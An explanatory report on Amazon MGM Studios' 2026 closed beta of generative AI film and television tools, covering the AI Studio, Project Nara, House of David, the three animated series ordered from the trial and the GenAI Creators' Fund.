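# Amazon MGM Studios' closed beta of AI film and television tools, March to May 2026

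## Amazon's AI Studio and why it wanted a test with outside partners

Between March and May 2026, Amazon MGM Studios ran a closed beta, an invitation-only trial of unfinished software, for AI tools that help make films and series. The tools came from the AI Studio, a small unit led by the executive Albert Cheng. Masunaga (2026) reported in *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* that the testers had eight weeks to produce an animated short, and that Amazon agreed to pay for three animated series based on the results. According to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*, Amazon announced the series in late May, together with a fund for filmmakers and the underlying production platform, Project Nara. One of the three creators, Jorge Gutierrez, dropped out on 29 May after an online backlash.

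### Albert Cheng's unit

Cheng came to the job from the business side of streaming. His biography, in CAPE's *Albert Cheng*, lists 15 years at Disney, where his teams put television episodes on iTunes in 2005 and launched a network streaming service a year later. He joined Amazon in 2015 as chief operating officer of its studio, then became co-head of television, and later ran the Prime Video streaming service in the United States. (TheWrap, a Hollywood trade publication, dates his arrival to 2018. The biography is probably the better guide.)

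Cheng moved to AI in a reshuffle at the end of August 2025, which Walsh (2025) reported on the 29th in *Amazon Prime Video VP Albert Cheng shifts to role with AI content*. Mike Hopkins, who heads both Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, gave Cheng's old duties to the company's sports and advertising chief. In a memo quoted by IBC, Hopkins put Cheng in charge of "leading our investments in new tools for our creative partners". According to TheWrap's *Amazon Consolidates Prime Video Exec Role Into Sports and Advertising*, Hopkins wanted leaders with a single responsibility because they could decide faster, and he thought AI was changing the work too quickly for the old arrangement.

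Accounts differ on when the AI Studio began. Reuters put the launch in August 2025. Cheng told Masunaga "last fall", and her count of eight months back from early June 2026 gives roughly October. The most likely explanation is that Cheng got the job in August and a staff in the autumn. Around September, marsmag's *Amazon’s Next Big Bet* reported that Amazon was advertising for designers to join "a startup within Amazon" and build one workspace for storyboards, character design, animation and translation into other languages. The department heads followed in November. TheWrap's *Amazon Original Sports Content Head Matt Newman Joins AI Studios Division* listed Matt Newman for live action, Jessica Fan for animation and June Lee for business. All three already worked at Amazon. Newman had been commissioning sports documentaries, and before that he was co-head of movies.

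The unit stayed small on purpose. Cheng described it as a startup that follows Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's "two pizza" rule, which says a team should be small enough for two pizzas to feed. Most of its members are product engineers and scientists, with fewer from the creative and business sides.

### The argument from cost

Amazon says it is pursuing the effort because films and series cost too much. When the cost per title rises and the budget is fixed, a studio makes fewer titles and becomes more cautious about each one. Cheng wants Prime Video to have more original programmes for the same total spending, and he expects cheaper productions to let the studio try more unusual ideas and less familiar voices. He also hopes to shorten the wait between seasons.

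When Masunaga asked how far AI could reduce a show's budget, he said it could fall to half, or to almost a fifth. In Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), he spoke of making five movies for what Amazon would typically spend on one, which matches the more optimistic figure. These are an executive's estimates, and he cited no budget from a finished production for either. The range is also wide, from two shows for the usual budget of one to nearly five.

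Cheng told Axios in March that Amazon will keep using human writers, actors, directors and department heads as it pursues these savings. He gave an artistic reason for this, and also said the company needs human contributions throughout the process to protect its copyright. Amazon therefore needs AI tools that people can steer at every stage, and one that turned a script into a finished film by itself would be of limited use to the studio, even if it worked.

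### What Amazon announced in February

The public first learned of the beta on 4 February 2026 from a Reuters story, which Interaksyon ran in full as *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026). Amazon planned to open the trial to invited industry partners in March and expected to have results to share by May, but it did not define what would count as a result. The company had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, and it stressed that people would take part in every step of the creative work.

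Cheng told Reuters that his team was building tools for "the last mile", by which he meant the gap between consumer AI products and the fine control a director needs. He wanted characters to look the same from one shot to the next and the tools to work with software that artists already use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, would help, and filmmakers would be able to choose models from several outside suppliers. Cheng called it essential to protect intellectual property and to keep material made with the tools from being absorbed into other AI models.

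The way crews make a film and the way a video model generates a clip help explain why there is a last mile.

### From design to final edit

Film crews divide their work into three stages. In pre-production, designers decide how the characters, costumes and places will look, and storyboard artists draw the story as a row of panels, roughly one or more for each shot (a continuous piece of film between two cuts). For complicated scenes, a team may also make a previsualization, or "previs", a crude moving version with stand-in figures and provisional camera moves, to expose mistakes before a paid crew is on set. Production is the filming. In post-production, editors choose takes and cut them together, effects artists add what the camera could not record, and others finish the sound, music and colour. Subtitles and dubbing for other countries follow.

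In animation, editing starts before the shots are made. There are no spare takes to choose from, and every second on screen takes labour to produce, so editors first cut the storyboard panels together with a rough soundtrack to fix the timing. Only then do artists lay out each shot, animate it and produce the final images. A late change is expensive because it sends a shot back through several departments.

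Effects account for much of the budget of a spectacular production. According to Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*, a syndicated Los Angeles Times story, traditional computer graphics took hundreds of artists and months of work to place actors or crowds in a digital world. Some of that work is rotoscoping, or tracing around an actor frame by frame so that another background can go behind; much of it went to shops in India and other countries with lower wages. Around 2019, productions such as *The Mandalorian* began filming actors in front of huge LED screens that displayed the digital world. This mostly shifted the labour to before the shoot, since a virtual art department still spent months designing the backgrounds.

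In March 2026 Amazon was using AI to map scenes before filming and to help with effects afterwards. Cheng told Axios that a crew could now film something and "see near-final visuals the same day".

### How a video model makes a clip

Conventional 3D software, such as Maya or Blender, stores a scene as separate objects, like a figure with a skeleton, a lamp and a camera. An artist can lower the lamp without changing the other objects. A video model generates or alters moving images from text, pictures or other video. It produces the finished picture directly and normally has no separate objects to edit.

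Most current video models rely on a method called diffusion. In training, developers take an enormous number of clips with written descriptions, compress each clip into a block of numbers, and mix in random noise. They adjust a neural network until it can estimate, from the noisy version and the description, what to remove to recover the clip. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise. The network uses the user's written request to estimate what to remove, the software removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times. A decoder then turns the numbers into frames. Because the network usually processes many frames together, an object such as a horse tends to look the same from one second to the next.

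Users can also give the model a still picture, often as the opening frame, and have it continue from there, a method called image-to-video. This gives a filmmaker much more control over the look of a shot than a written description does, because an artist can correct the still before the model animates it.

The method explains the complaints, because the same request yields a different clip when the model starts from fresh noise. A clip usually lasts seconds, and the model may begin the next one with no record of the last, so a face or a jacket can change across a cut. If a director likes a take but wants the actor's hat an inch lower, the new version may fix the hat but change the actor's expression. This matters little for a single amusing clip, but a series needs hundreds of shots that belong together, and its director needs to be able to change one thing at a time.

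### The case of *House of David*

Amazon used an existing series, *House of David*, as its example of what AI could do. Jon Erwin created the biblical drama for Prime Video with his company, Wonder Project. He and Cheng discussed the series together at NATPE Global, a television trade conference in Miami, on the day of the Reuters story.

The most prominent use of AI in the first season was the origin story of Goliath in the sixth episode, with its rain, mountains and winged angels. Erwin first used AI images as a better form of previs, then found that his team could raise some of them to broadcast quality. In a customer interview published by Runway, a company that sells video models, he said that the sequence took a couple of weeks instead of the four or five months a traditional process would have taken, and that the hard part was making the shots match. Runway published the interview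 to attract customers, so the time saved is a satisfied client's estimate. His remark about matching shots is more credible because it doesn't help Runway sell its models.

The second season, released in October 2025, used AI on a larger scale, especially in the battles. Erwin filmed real actors and generated much of the world around them. In TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*, he compared the filmed performance to the hand inside a puppet and the digital surroundings to the puppet. The editors cut this material together with live-action footage, and a few performers could appear in an army of thousands.

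Counts of the AI shots vary a little. Those for the first season range from about 70 to 73. For the second, TheWrap reported 350 to 400 "images", the Miami Herald reported 400 shots, and Erwin said in Miami that there were more than 350, as quoted by Chattaway in *Newsbites*. The second season therefore had roughly five times as many as the first.

Erwin's team made these shots with three kinds of AI tool, used in sequence: image generators for the stills, video generators to animate them, and "up-res" tools to raise the resolution to what television requires. According to mxdwn, the first season used Midjourney for images, Magnific and Topaz for enlargement, and Runway and Kling for video, alongside ordinary effects programs such as Nuke and After Effects. For the second season, Erwin mentioned tools from Runway, Luma, Google and Adobe, and said there were 10 to 15 core tools by the end.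 The Miami Herald's total of 30 also includes traditional software. Vu Technologies (2025), which supplied two LED walls and remotely controlled cameras, added that the crew generated new material from reference photographs of the first season, a practical way to keep the look consistent.

The best cost figure comes from Jeff Thomas, a generative AI filmmaker who directed two episodes of the second season. He told the Los Angeles Times that each episode cost less than $5 million, whereas studios had expected such a show to cost $12 million to $15 million per episode. That would be a saving of at least 58 per cent, which is within Cheng's range. Erwin declined to disclose the budgets, and in Miami he said only that the whole first season had cost less than one episode of some larger streaming shows and had employed 600 people.

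AI was not the only reason the first season was cheap. The season had 850 effects shots, according to Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, and AI played a part in 73 of them, under 9 per cent. Thomas also compares a real budget with a guess about a production that nobody made. Erwin now has a business interest in how much credit AI gets. In April 2026 he launched Innovative Dreams, a production services company backed by AWS, according to its technology partner, Luma (2026).

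Erwin went further with AI in his next project, *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part companion to the series that reached Prime Video in May 2026. He filmed all of it on a Los Angeles soundstage in one week with a crew of 100. He generated the parting of the Red Sea in under an hour with models from Kling and Luma, tried 18 versions, and projected a wave on the LED wall so that the lead actor, Ben Kingsley, had something to react to. The palace columns were cardboard boxes that he used AI to cover with carvings. Kingsley's performance was off limits to AI. Erwin puts the general saving at more than 70 per cent, but again no budget has been published.

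The second season of *House of David* reached viewers about five weeks after Hopkins gave Cheng his new job. The AI models that Erwin named came from other companies, and his crew had joined them together by hand, after long practice. The series is decent evidence that a skilled team can put AI footage into an expensive-looking drama, but it gave the AI Studio hardly any evidence about Amazon's own software, or about what filmmakers without that practice could do with it.

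That is probably why Amazon wanted outsiders. Cheng came closest to saying so when he discussed the later fund, which he said was meant to support creators who wanted to try the tools and would "also give us feedback". Raf Soltanovich, who oversees technology for Prime Video and the studio, told Axios in March that work with filmmakers had already helped his technical staff understand creative concerns and see where more research was needed. A team made up mostly of engineers and scientists would have had trouble learning this alone. By February the team was working with two producers, Robert Stromberg and Kunal Nayyar, and the animator Colin Brady.

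## Who took part and what they were asked to make

Amazon named outside partners in February and again in May, with no names in common. The February partners were already working with the AI Studio before the closed beta opened. The May partners made the three projects that Amazon ordered as series. Amazon has not published a full list of testers, so it's unclear whether the two groups did the same job.

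### The partners Amazon named in February

Robert Stromberg, who works through his company Secret City, won two Academy Awards for art direction before directing *Maleficent*, Disney's live-action retelling of Sleeping Beauty. Kunal Nayyar, who played Raj in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, now also produces through Good Karma Productions. Colin Brady is an animator who used to work at Pixar and the effects company Industrial Light & Magic. Around 2021, the animation news site Cartoon Brew listed him among the people behind AMGI, a start-up that hoped to make high-end animation in a fraction of the normal time.

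Reuters reported, in a story carried by Interaksyon, that Brady, Stromberg and Nayyar were working with the AI Studio while it explored new tools and how best to use them. That description fits advisers as well as testers. Amazon didn't tell Reuters which tools the three had tried, or on what material, and it left them out of its May announcement. Brady would have suited a trial of animation software. Stromberg and Nayyar come mostly from live action and may have worked on something else, but this is a guess. One of them may also have made a short film that Amazon turned down.

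### The makers of the three projects

BuzzFeed Studios is the production arm of the online publisher BuzzFeed. Its project, *Cupcake & Friends*, reuses The Good Advice Cupcake, a character that BuzzFeed owns and that the artist Loryn Brantz created while she worked there. Brantz took no part in the project, and BuzzFeed said in Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans* that it would have liked to involve her but that she refused because she opposes AI in all its forms. Brantz said that someone leaked the talks to her, that she pleaded with BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, to stop, and that he tried to get her to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Both accounts could be true, since companies often ask for such an agreement before discussing a confidential project.

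BuzzFeed also said that people would do the writing, storytelling and animation, with AI as a tool to help them. It compared this to Disney's adoption of Xerox machines to make "inbetweening" easier, meaning the drawing of the frames between an animator's main poses. (The comparison is a bit off. Disney used the machines to copy finished drawings onto clear sheets, which replaced the people who had traced them by hand.)

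Albie Hecht is chief content officer of pocket.watch, a company that builds programmes and products around children's YouTube stars. He was once president of entertainment at Nickelodeon, and Amazon credits him with developing *SpongeBob SquarePants*. His project, *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, turns one of those stars, Diana, into a member of a space-travelling pop group. Amazon calls her the most followed girl on YouTube.

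Jorge R. Gutierrez, the creator of *Punky Duck*, is a Mexican animator who made *El Tigre* for Nickelodeon and *Maya and the Three* for Netflix. His feature film, *The Book of Life*, took more than a decade to win approval, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jorge Gutierrez faces backlash over use of AI in ‘Punky Duck’* (2026). He was an unlikely participant because he had mocked AI online for three years, and in 2025 he called it a "mutant AI cockroach". He told the newspaper that *Punky Duck* was a big experiment that might not work. He withdrew two days after the announcement. In his statement, which Lang quoted in Cartoon Brew, he said he had wanted to show new and experienced artists, inside and outside the studios, driving the technology.

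These people are experienced in children's entertainment, which made them a sensible choice for a software trial, because an artist who knows what a finished shot should look like can tell an engineer exactly what is wrong with a bad one. Gutierrez was also presumably new to such tools, which makes him a better test of the software than Erwin's practised crew on *House of David*. But Amazon has not said how much of the hands-on work its own staff did for him or the others.

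The choice of projects fits less well with Cheng's hope that cheaper production would let the studio take chances on unfamiliar voices. Two of the three projects used a character or star with an existing audience. Only Gutierrez's was a wholly new idea, and he told Cartoon Brew (*Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects*) that it felt like "a miracle" for anyone to take a chance on an original.

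### Joining the trial

Amazon has not published the rules of the trial. This account draws on remarks by Cheng and the makers, Amazon's press release and a few news reports.

Those invited to the beta were not necessarily given a brief. Gutierrez says he pitched *Punky Duck*, so he seems to have brought the idea himself and gone through something like the usual process of selling a project to a studio. BuzzFeed already owned its character when it joined. It is not publicly known how the AI Studio decided whom to approach or whether it rejected other pitches.

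Participants then got access to Project Nara, an online workspace where a team can generate and edit video, leave comments and track each piece's progress. Amazon restricts the platform to its own studio and to creators it selects for the GenAI Creators' Fund, so filmmakers outside the programme can't repeat the work with the same software, and reviewers can't compare Nara with the commercial tools that Erwin used.

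While interviewing Cheng, Masunaga said Cheng had described some production crews as having more than 100 people, fewer than in the past. It isn't clear whether Cheng meant the crews of these shorts. *The Old Stories: Moses* had a crew of 100, so he may well have been thinking of live action. The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform* reports that Cheng told the trade paper Variety that all three projects involved human actors and voice talent.

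### The GenAI Creators' Fund

The money came from the GenAI Creators' Fund, which Amazon MGM Studios and AWS back jointly. The press release, which TV Series Finale reproduced at length, sets out three kinds of recipient and offers each something different:

- Professional filmmakers get help with working out how to use generative AI in a production.
- Creators who have built a large online audience, but have never had professional production tools, can get grants for short films and proofs of concept. A proof of concept is a small sample that shows whether an idea or a technique works.
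- Start-ups that build production technology get access to experts at the studio and AWS, who can test their products on real film work.

This wording explicitly promises grants only to the online creators. The press has interpreted it more generously. TheWrap reported in *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* that the fund provides the same service to start-ups, and Agence France-Presse wrote in *Amazon greenlights AI-generated shows for children* (2026) that it pays all three kinds of recipient. The reporters may have had fuller information or simplified. The difference is considerable for a start-up, which would still need money for salaries if it received only expert advice.

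Gutierrez belongs with the professional filmmakers. BuzzFeed and pocket.watch fit best among the online creators, although both are companies with staff and Hecht has spent much of his career in television. Amazon named no start-up in the first round. AWS has a commercial reason to want some, because a start-up that builds its product on Amazon's cloud becomes a customer. Cartoon Brew reported that Amazon is looking for projects that use AI in previsualization, the production workflow and making "assets", the reusable characters, props and settings of an animated world.

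Amazon announced the fund on 27 May and, on the same day, presented three projects that it said had originated from it. Either the fund had been paying people for weeks before the announcement, or Amazon later gave the name to money it had already spent. Masunaga describes the fund as support for filmmakers who wanted to use the toolkit, which fits the first explanation better.

Amazon hasn't disclosed the size of the grants, according to The Decoder. The three shorts were small productions with a known start and finish, which made the trial a chance to check Cheng's estimates of the savings. But without the grant amounts or any other budget figure, outsiders can't estimate what the shorts cost.

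### The film each team made

Reports differ on what the teams had to deliver. Masunaga called it an animated short. The Decoder called it a pilot, normally a complete trial episode that a studio uses to decide whether to make a series. Clownfish TV's *Animator Jorge Gutierrez got death threats over AI. Then he quit* (2026) called Gutierrez's work a "sizzle", a brief promotional reel, and said it resembled stop-motion and used his own character designs. "Short film" is probably the safest description because it matches the fund's terms. None of these reports gives a running time.

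The length matters because Gutierrez compared the work with a pilot. He told the May conference that he was used to spending two years on one, and that Amazon had greenlit the series *Punky Duck* after two months. Taken literally, that is twelve times as fast, but several things besides software could account for the difference. A sizzle reel has far less finished animation than a full episode. Part of his usual two years was also spent waiting for executives, as he suggested when he described how long he was used to waiting. *The Book of Life* is an extreme case, where rejections by studios caused much of the delay. He also had an unusually eager buyer in Amazon, because the unit that supplied the tools wanted finished work by May.

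### Feedback to the engineers

Cheng wanted feedback from the testers, but little is public about what BuzzFeed, Hecht or Gutierrez told the engineers, or how quickly the software changed as a result.

The best account of such an exchange is Amazon's own description of how its in-house team FuzzyPixel made *Flicker*, an animated short that Cris Fudge wrote and directed. The team began conventionally, with concept art, storyboards and 3D sets, and it held dailies, the regular sessions in which a crew reviews new footage. Scientists and engineers worked alongside the artists throughout. Fudge had expected the AI tools to produce the visuals quickly from the team's drawings and models, but the artists spent more and more time fixing the software's mistakes as deadlines approached.

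A scientist named Seungbae Bang then built a method that gave the animators more precise control. He had already moved to another high-priority project and did the work in his own time. Amazon presents this as a story about kindness, but it is also a frank admission that the tools were not ready, and it is more believable because it appears on the company's own press site. It also makes the feedback process look rather fragile, because *Flicker* got its solution from a scientist who knew the film and cared enough to help. An outside team with a few weeks to deliver would have been less likely to get such help unless Amazon assigned people to provide it.

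### How many shorts Amazon chose from

At the end of the trial, Amazon looked at the shorts and ordered three series. Masunaga wrote that it chose them "out of those" the testers had made, which suggests there were more than three, but The Decoder mentions only the three teams. If Amazon ordered a series from every team, the orders are little evidence of the work's quality. If a dozen teams took part, the three are the best of the batch, and the others might show more clearly where the software fails. Amazon has not said how many shorts were made or what standard it used to judge them.

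Amazon also had a stake in what it was judging, since it built the tools, paid the testers and bought the results. An order from Amazon is therefore weaker evidence for the software than an order from a rival studio would be, though this doesn't mean that the shorts were bad.

### Eight weeks or five

The testers had eight weeks to produce a short, according to Masunaga. The Decoder, drawing on Variety's reporting, says each of the three teams had five weeks to produce its pilot. Gutierrez told Cartoon Brew that his project went from first pitch to greenlight in two months, and Agence France-Presse reported "a couple of months" for the other two projects.

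These figures probably measure different parts of the same process. Clownfish TV reports that Gutierrez went from pitch to greenlight in roughly two months, including five weeks of production. The article is a second-hand compilation and would be weak evidence by itself, but its account fits nearly all the other evidence. If five of the eight weeks (about two months) were spent making the film, that left three for the pitch, setup and Amazon's decision. Masunaga's wording would then be slightly imprecise, because she attributes all eight weeks to production.

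An eight-week process also fits Amazon's February statement that the closed beta would open in March. Eight weeks before the announcement on 27 May was 1 April, and five weeks before it was 22 April. Amazon needed some time to prepare the announcement after making its choice, so an eight-week process would most likely have started in the last days of March or earlier.

### The link to the February announcement

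The newsletter Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* reports that Cheng discussed Project Nara's development and "beta test period" at the May conference, and Masunaga called the makers of the shorts beta testers. Neither explicitly identifies this as the closed beta Amazon had announced in February. The link is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the same unit ran both, the dates agree, and Amazon had results to present in the month it had promised them.

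In February Amazon described tools for films and television in general, but everything it is known to have ordered from the trial is animation for children. It may have run live-action tests that it chose not to publicise, which would also explain why Stromberg and Nayyar stopped being mentioned publicly. Testing continued after the announcement. Masunaga reported in early June that Project Nara was still in beta.

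## The pre-production and post-production tools

Project Nara puts several AI models inside an online workplace for film crews. According to The Decoder, Cheng said that the video generators now on sale were built for social media, and that creators often complain that AI "will not do what you want it to do". To address this, Amazon surrounds the models with production software, so that artists can guide a shot before a model generates it and repair it afterwards. The public details come mostly from Amazon's press release of May 2026, its account of *Flicker* and its job advertisements. These sources describe what Amazon wants Nara to do much more fully than how well it works.

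### The shared workspace

Amazon hasn't published a list of the inputs the workspace accepts. The *Flicker* team gave its models paintings and 3D objects, and most video models also take text prompts and existing clips. Users get new clips, which they can discuss and revise.

Keeping track of versions matters more with AI, because a model can produce a dozen versions of a shot while an animator is still working on one. Somebody has to know which version the director approved and which one is in the current edit. Studios already buy programs for this, such as Autodesk's Flow Production Tracking for schedules and Adobe's Frame.io for comments on video. Nara puts these functions in the same program as the generator, so an artist can read the director's comment and act on it there.

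Trade reports may exaggerate the workspace's speed. TVBEurope's *AWS provides infrastructure for Amazon MGM Studios’ new AI animated projects* mentions real-time video generation. But TV Technology, whose wording seems closer to Amazon's own, ends its list of the workspace's functions with "track progress in real time". Amazon may have meant only that everyone on the team sees changes at once. It has not said how long a clip takes to generate.

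A shared generator also brings risks that an ordinary tracking program doesn't have. If engineers replace a model halfway through a series, a regenerated shot may no longer match the shots the team has already approved. The whole team also has to wait if the generator is overloaded on the last day before a deadline. Around September 2026, Amazon advertised for an engineer to work on CreativeFlux, the system that trains and runs the models behind Nara. The job included building automatic tests to catch any decline in a model's quality before artists used it, with people checking the results where necessary, and adding computing capacity when a production had a deadline.

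(Most of these advertisements are undated copies on other recruitment sites, which carried them between about May and September, so they give only a rough timeline.)

### Links to the programs artists already use

Amazon says that Nara works with five products or families of products:

- Maya, from Autodesk, is a standard program at large studios for building 3D characters, fitting them with a rig (a digital skeleton) and animating them.
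- Blender does much the same work and is free.
- Nuke is a compositing program. It combines separate layers, such as an actor, a background and some smoke, into one picture.
- Unreal Engine, a game engine from Epic Games, draws 3D scenes fast enough for a crew to move a camera through them live. Film crews use it for previs and LED walls.
- Adobe's programs include Photoshop for painting, Premiere for editing, and After Effects for animated graphics and many visual effects.

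Amazon has not explained what passes through these links. Judging by *Flicker*, an artist probably poses a character in Maya or Blender, and Nara gives the posed figure to a video model as a guide. The resulting clip can then go to Nuke or an Adobe program for correction and editing.

Getting the work back into these programs is harder than sending it out, because the returned clip is normally a flat picture. A compositor who wants to put smoke behind the figure has to know which parts of the picture show the figure and how far away everything is. Software can estimate both, though hair, glass and fast movement often cause errors. Amazon has advertised for a Prime Video scientist to improve this kind of software, including depth estimation and matting, which means cutting out an object along its soft edges. The job may not have been in Cheng's unit.

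Professionals value the links mainly because they can finish a shot by hand when the model fails. For example, a compositor may be able to lower an actor's hat in Nuke without changing the actor's expression. Studios have also spent years building characters, writing custom scripts and training staff for these programs, and their contractors exchange files in the same formats. An AI system that didn't work with these programs would have to be very good before a studio switched to it.

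The makers of the programs are adding AI themselves. Beier (2026), in *Adobe Puts a Prompt Layer Across Pro Video*, reported in September that Premiere could generate material in the editing timeline and that After Effects could turn a written request into the program's own operations. The After Effects method avoids much of the flat-picture problem because the artist should be able to adjust those operations afterwards. Amazon therefore can't rely on the links alone to distinguish Nara.

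It is also unclear how many of the links worked during the beta. Amazon wrote in its account of *Flicker* that its workspace "will connect" AI tools with the five products, but made the same claim in the present tense in the May press release. Around September, Amazon was still advertising for an engineer to help build and debug such links, with Maya, After Effects, Adobe Animate and Storyboard Pro as examples. The last two are for drawn animation and storyboards, and would suit a studio that had just ordered cartoons. Blender, Nuke and Unreal Engine weren't listed, but the list gave only examples, so Amazon hadn't necessarily dropped them.

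### Agents with a memory of the production

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. Amazon describes Nara's agents as "production-aware" and says they carry "full creative context across titles" (films or series). The company has not given an example of a task an agent has completed.

The agent could plausibly prepare requests for a video model. An artist might ask for a character to enter the kitchen at night. The agent would look up the character's approved design, the kitchen from an earlier episode and the director's comments on night scenes, then add them to the request. This would save the artist from assembling the same material for hundreds of shots. But if the director had changed the character's jacket the week before and the agent found the old design, the video would show the wrong jacket.

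An agent's memory is useful within a series, but the benefit of carrying it from one title to another is less clear, unless the second is a sequel or a spin-off. A new show needs its own style, and BuzzFeed would presumably not want its unreleased designs to help pocket.watch. Amazon promises "compounding intelligence" that makes each production faster than the last, but does not explain whether Nara stores notes, reuses successful methods or trains its models on finished work. The beta could hardly have tested this, because the three known teams made their first projects at about the same time.

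Amazon has been more specific about agents for technical support. Its job advertisement *Lead Support Engineer, AI Studios Engineering* (2026), posted on 10 March 2026, around the start of the beta, was for one person to handle all help requests from Nara's users. This person would build AI agents to answer some requests and would pass recurring problems to the engineers. The shorts were probably in production by late April, which left little time to hire anyone, let alone build the agents. The testers may well have taken their problems straight to the engineers, which is good for feedback but would be hard to sustain with many more users.

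### An animated shot from storyboard to approval

The example below is an invented four-second shot in which a girl in a yellow raincoat lifts a lantern and turns towards a door. The steps for making it follow Amazon's account of *Flicker* where possible and ordinary animation practice elsewhere. Amazon doesn't say whether the *Flicker* team used Nara itself or earlier tools.

1. A storyboard artist draws the action in two panels, and an editor times them against a rough soundtrack. If the director finds the action confusing, the artist redraws the panels, which costs very little.
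2. Designers paint the girl, the lantern and the room. Other artists build 3D versions and give the girl a rig.
3. Engineers fine-tune a video model on the paintings, which means giving it a little extra training so that it imitates their style. The team can use this model for the whole film.
4. An animator poses the 3D girl at the important moments, and a layout artist places the camera.
5. The model takes the posed scene, a painting and a short written request, and generates five versions of the shot. It adds the shine of the coat, the light from the lantern and the movement between the poses.
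6. The director and the animator review the versions. They like the third, but the coat has lost a button and the lantern jumps to the girl's other hand. The lantern spoils the action, so they send the shot back to step 4, where the animator adds more poses.
7. The model generates the shot again. The lantern now stays in the correct hand, but the button is still missing. The director also has to check the girl's face again, because the model has redrawn the entire picture.
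8. A compositor paints in the button with Nuke, and the editor puts the shot into the film. Next to the previous shot the coat looks too dark, so the compositor corrects the colour.
9. The director approves the shot, and a coordinator marks that version as final in the workspace.

The model generates pictures only in steps 5 and 7. In conventional 3D animation, those steps would need surface and lighting artists, more work from the animator, and a long wait for rendering. The saving could be large if most shots needed one or two attempts, but it would shrink quickly if they usually took ten or if every version needed a day of painting.

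The *Flicker* team spent much of its time on repairs until Seungbae Bang linked the positions of a character's rig to the model's output. This gave the animators better control in their equivalent of step 4. Fudge, the film's director, said that only an experienced animator can judge the quality of AI movement. If he is right, a studio can't save much by handing step 6 to junior staff.

Amazon has not published how many versions the models generated for each approved shot in the beta or how many hours people spent on repairs, both of which outsiders would need to know. It may well have similar records, since around May it advertised for a manager to track how much the AI Studio's work reduced costs and shortened schedules.

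### From the set to the cloud

Live action starts with footage of real people, so Nara also has what Amazon calls a "camera-to-cloud data bridge". On a traditional digital shoot, an assistant copies the camera's memory cards to hard drives and sends the drives to the editors and effects companies. A camera-to-cloud system uploads the material during the shoot, often as small copies first and full-quality files later.

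Besides pictures, the "data" can include camera and crew records of the time of each frame, the lens, the camera's settings and sometimes its position. An effects artist putting a dragon behind an actor needs much of this information, because the dragon has to move as if the same camera had filmed it. If the information is lost between departments, someone has to reconstruct it from the picture. Amazon says its link preserves data from the set through production, but it hasn't said which data or which cameras.

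Such a link can fail because the internet connection at a desert location is too slow, the clocks on two devices are out of sync, or a program discards the lens information when it converts a file. The three animated projects would have done little to test for these problems, although Cheng said they involved human actors, and the productions may have recorded their performances for reference.

Amazon was already moving its other production work to the cloud. Amazon's *Software Development Engineer, Production and Post Production Technology* (2026), a January job advertisement, describes a separate system called Studio in the Cloud. The system covers nine kinds of work, including editing, sound, colour and effects, from the original camera footage to final delivery. Nara could take its footage from this system, which would save Amazon from building the same connection twice, but the company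 has not explained how the two relate.

A fast route from the set would help with the two uses that Cheng described to Axios in March. The first was mapping scenes before filming. A director could give a model a page of script and some location photographs, and quickly get a previsualization for planning camera positions. Mistakes in the previsualization would matter only if the crew relied on them, for example by planning a camera move through a spot where the real building has a wall.

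The second use was to support post-production effects by producing near-final images on the day of the shoot. The crew would film an actor on a partly built set, upload the take and have a model fill in the surroundings. If the actor was looking in the wrong direction, the director could reshoot the take while the cast and the set were still there. In a traditional production, the director might not discover the mistake until weeks later.

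Cheng said that AI had made production faster and reduced bottlenecks, but he gave Axios no figures and named no production. "Near-final" is also vague, since a picture can look finished on a monitor and still have flickering edges or too little detail for a large television. His remarks concerned Amazon's use of AI in general, so the results may have come partly or wholly from other companies' tools. Erwin had used such tools in a similar way for *The Old Stories: Moses*, so same-day images are believable, but they are weak evidence for Nara.

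### Live-action and effects tools

Amazon's job advertisements suggest that Nara's live-action tools were less mature than its animation tools. Around June, Amazon was seeking a senior manager to ensure that Nara's live-action and effects functions "ship on time" and are good enough for filmmakers. The job also covered "digital second unit" productions. A second unit is a smaller crew that films landscapes, stunts and other shots that don't need the main director, so a digital one would presumably generate some of these shots.

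The job advertisement for an engineer from around September draws a similar distinction between Amazon's own AI models for animation, called Genies, and "copilots" for live action and effects. "Copilot" usually means an assistant that helps a person use software. Amazon may have chosen the word because a model has less to invent in live action, where the actor's face and performance already exist and the studio wants to keep them.

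Amazon MGM Studios posted two other job advertisements around July. *AI/VFX R&D Lead* is for someone with eight years in visual effects who would compare new AI tools, organise test shoots where necessary, and turn successful experiments into methods that production crews could repeat. Some tests could take place before the studio had greenlit a project. The other is for an education manager who would train effects supervisors and help coordinate test shoots with other companies' tools. The AI Studio was evidently still comparing its options for live action two months after it announced Nara.

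Some live-action work was already under way. By March, the studio had posted an advertisement, *Creative Executive, AI Studio*, for people to produce generative live-action projects. They would use AI for storyboards and concept images before filming, and for effects and compositing afterwards, up to "final pixel delivery", meaning pictures good enough for the finished programme. The June advertisement describes the manager, on a typical day, checking a new function with the effects supervisor of an active production. Recruiters write such passages to attract applicants, so this one may not describe a real day. Most likely, in mid-2026 Amazon's own crews were using some unfinished live-action tools, and no outside tester had publicly shown work made with them.

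Amazon has not published a list of these tools, but a rival's product suggests what they might include. In *'World’s First' Hybrid Film Production Platform Debuts*, Priestley (2026) reported in November that the rival, Topview, was selling software that could change the lighting in existing footage, replace a green screen, add extras to a crowd and generate new camera angles without returning to the set. This list comes from Topview itself. The last function is the most ambitious, because the model has to invent parts of the actor and the room that were never filmed.

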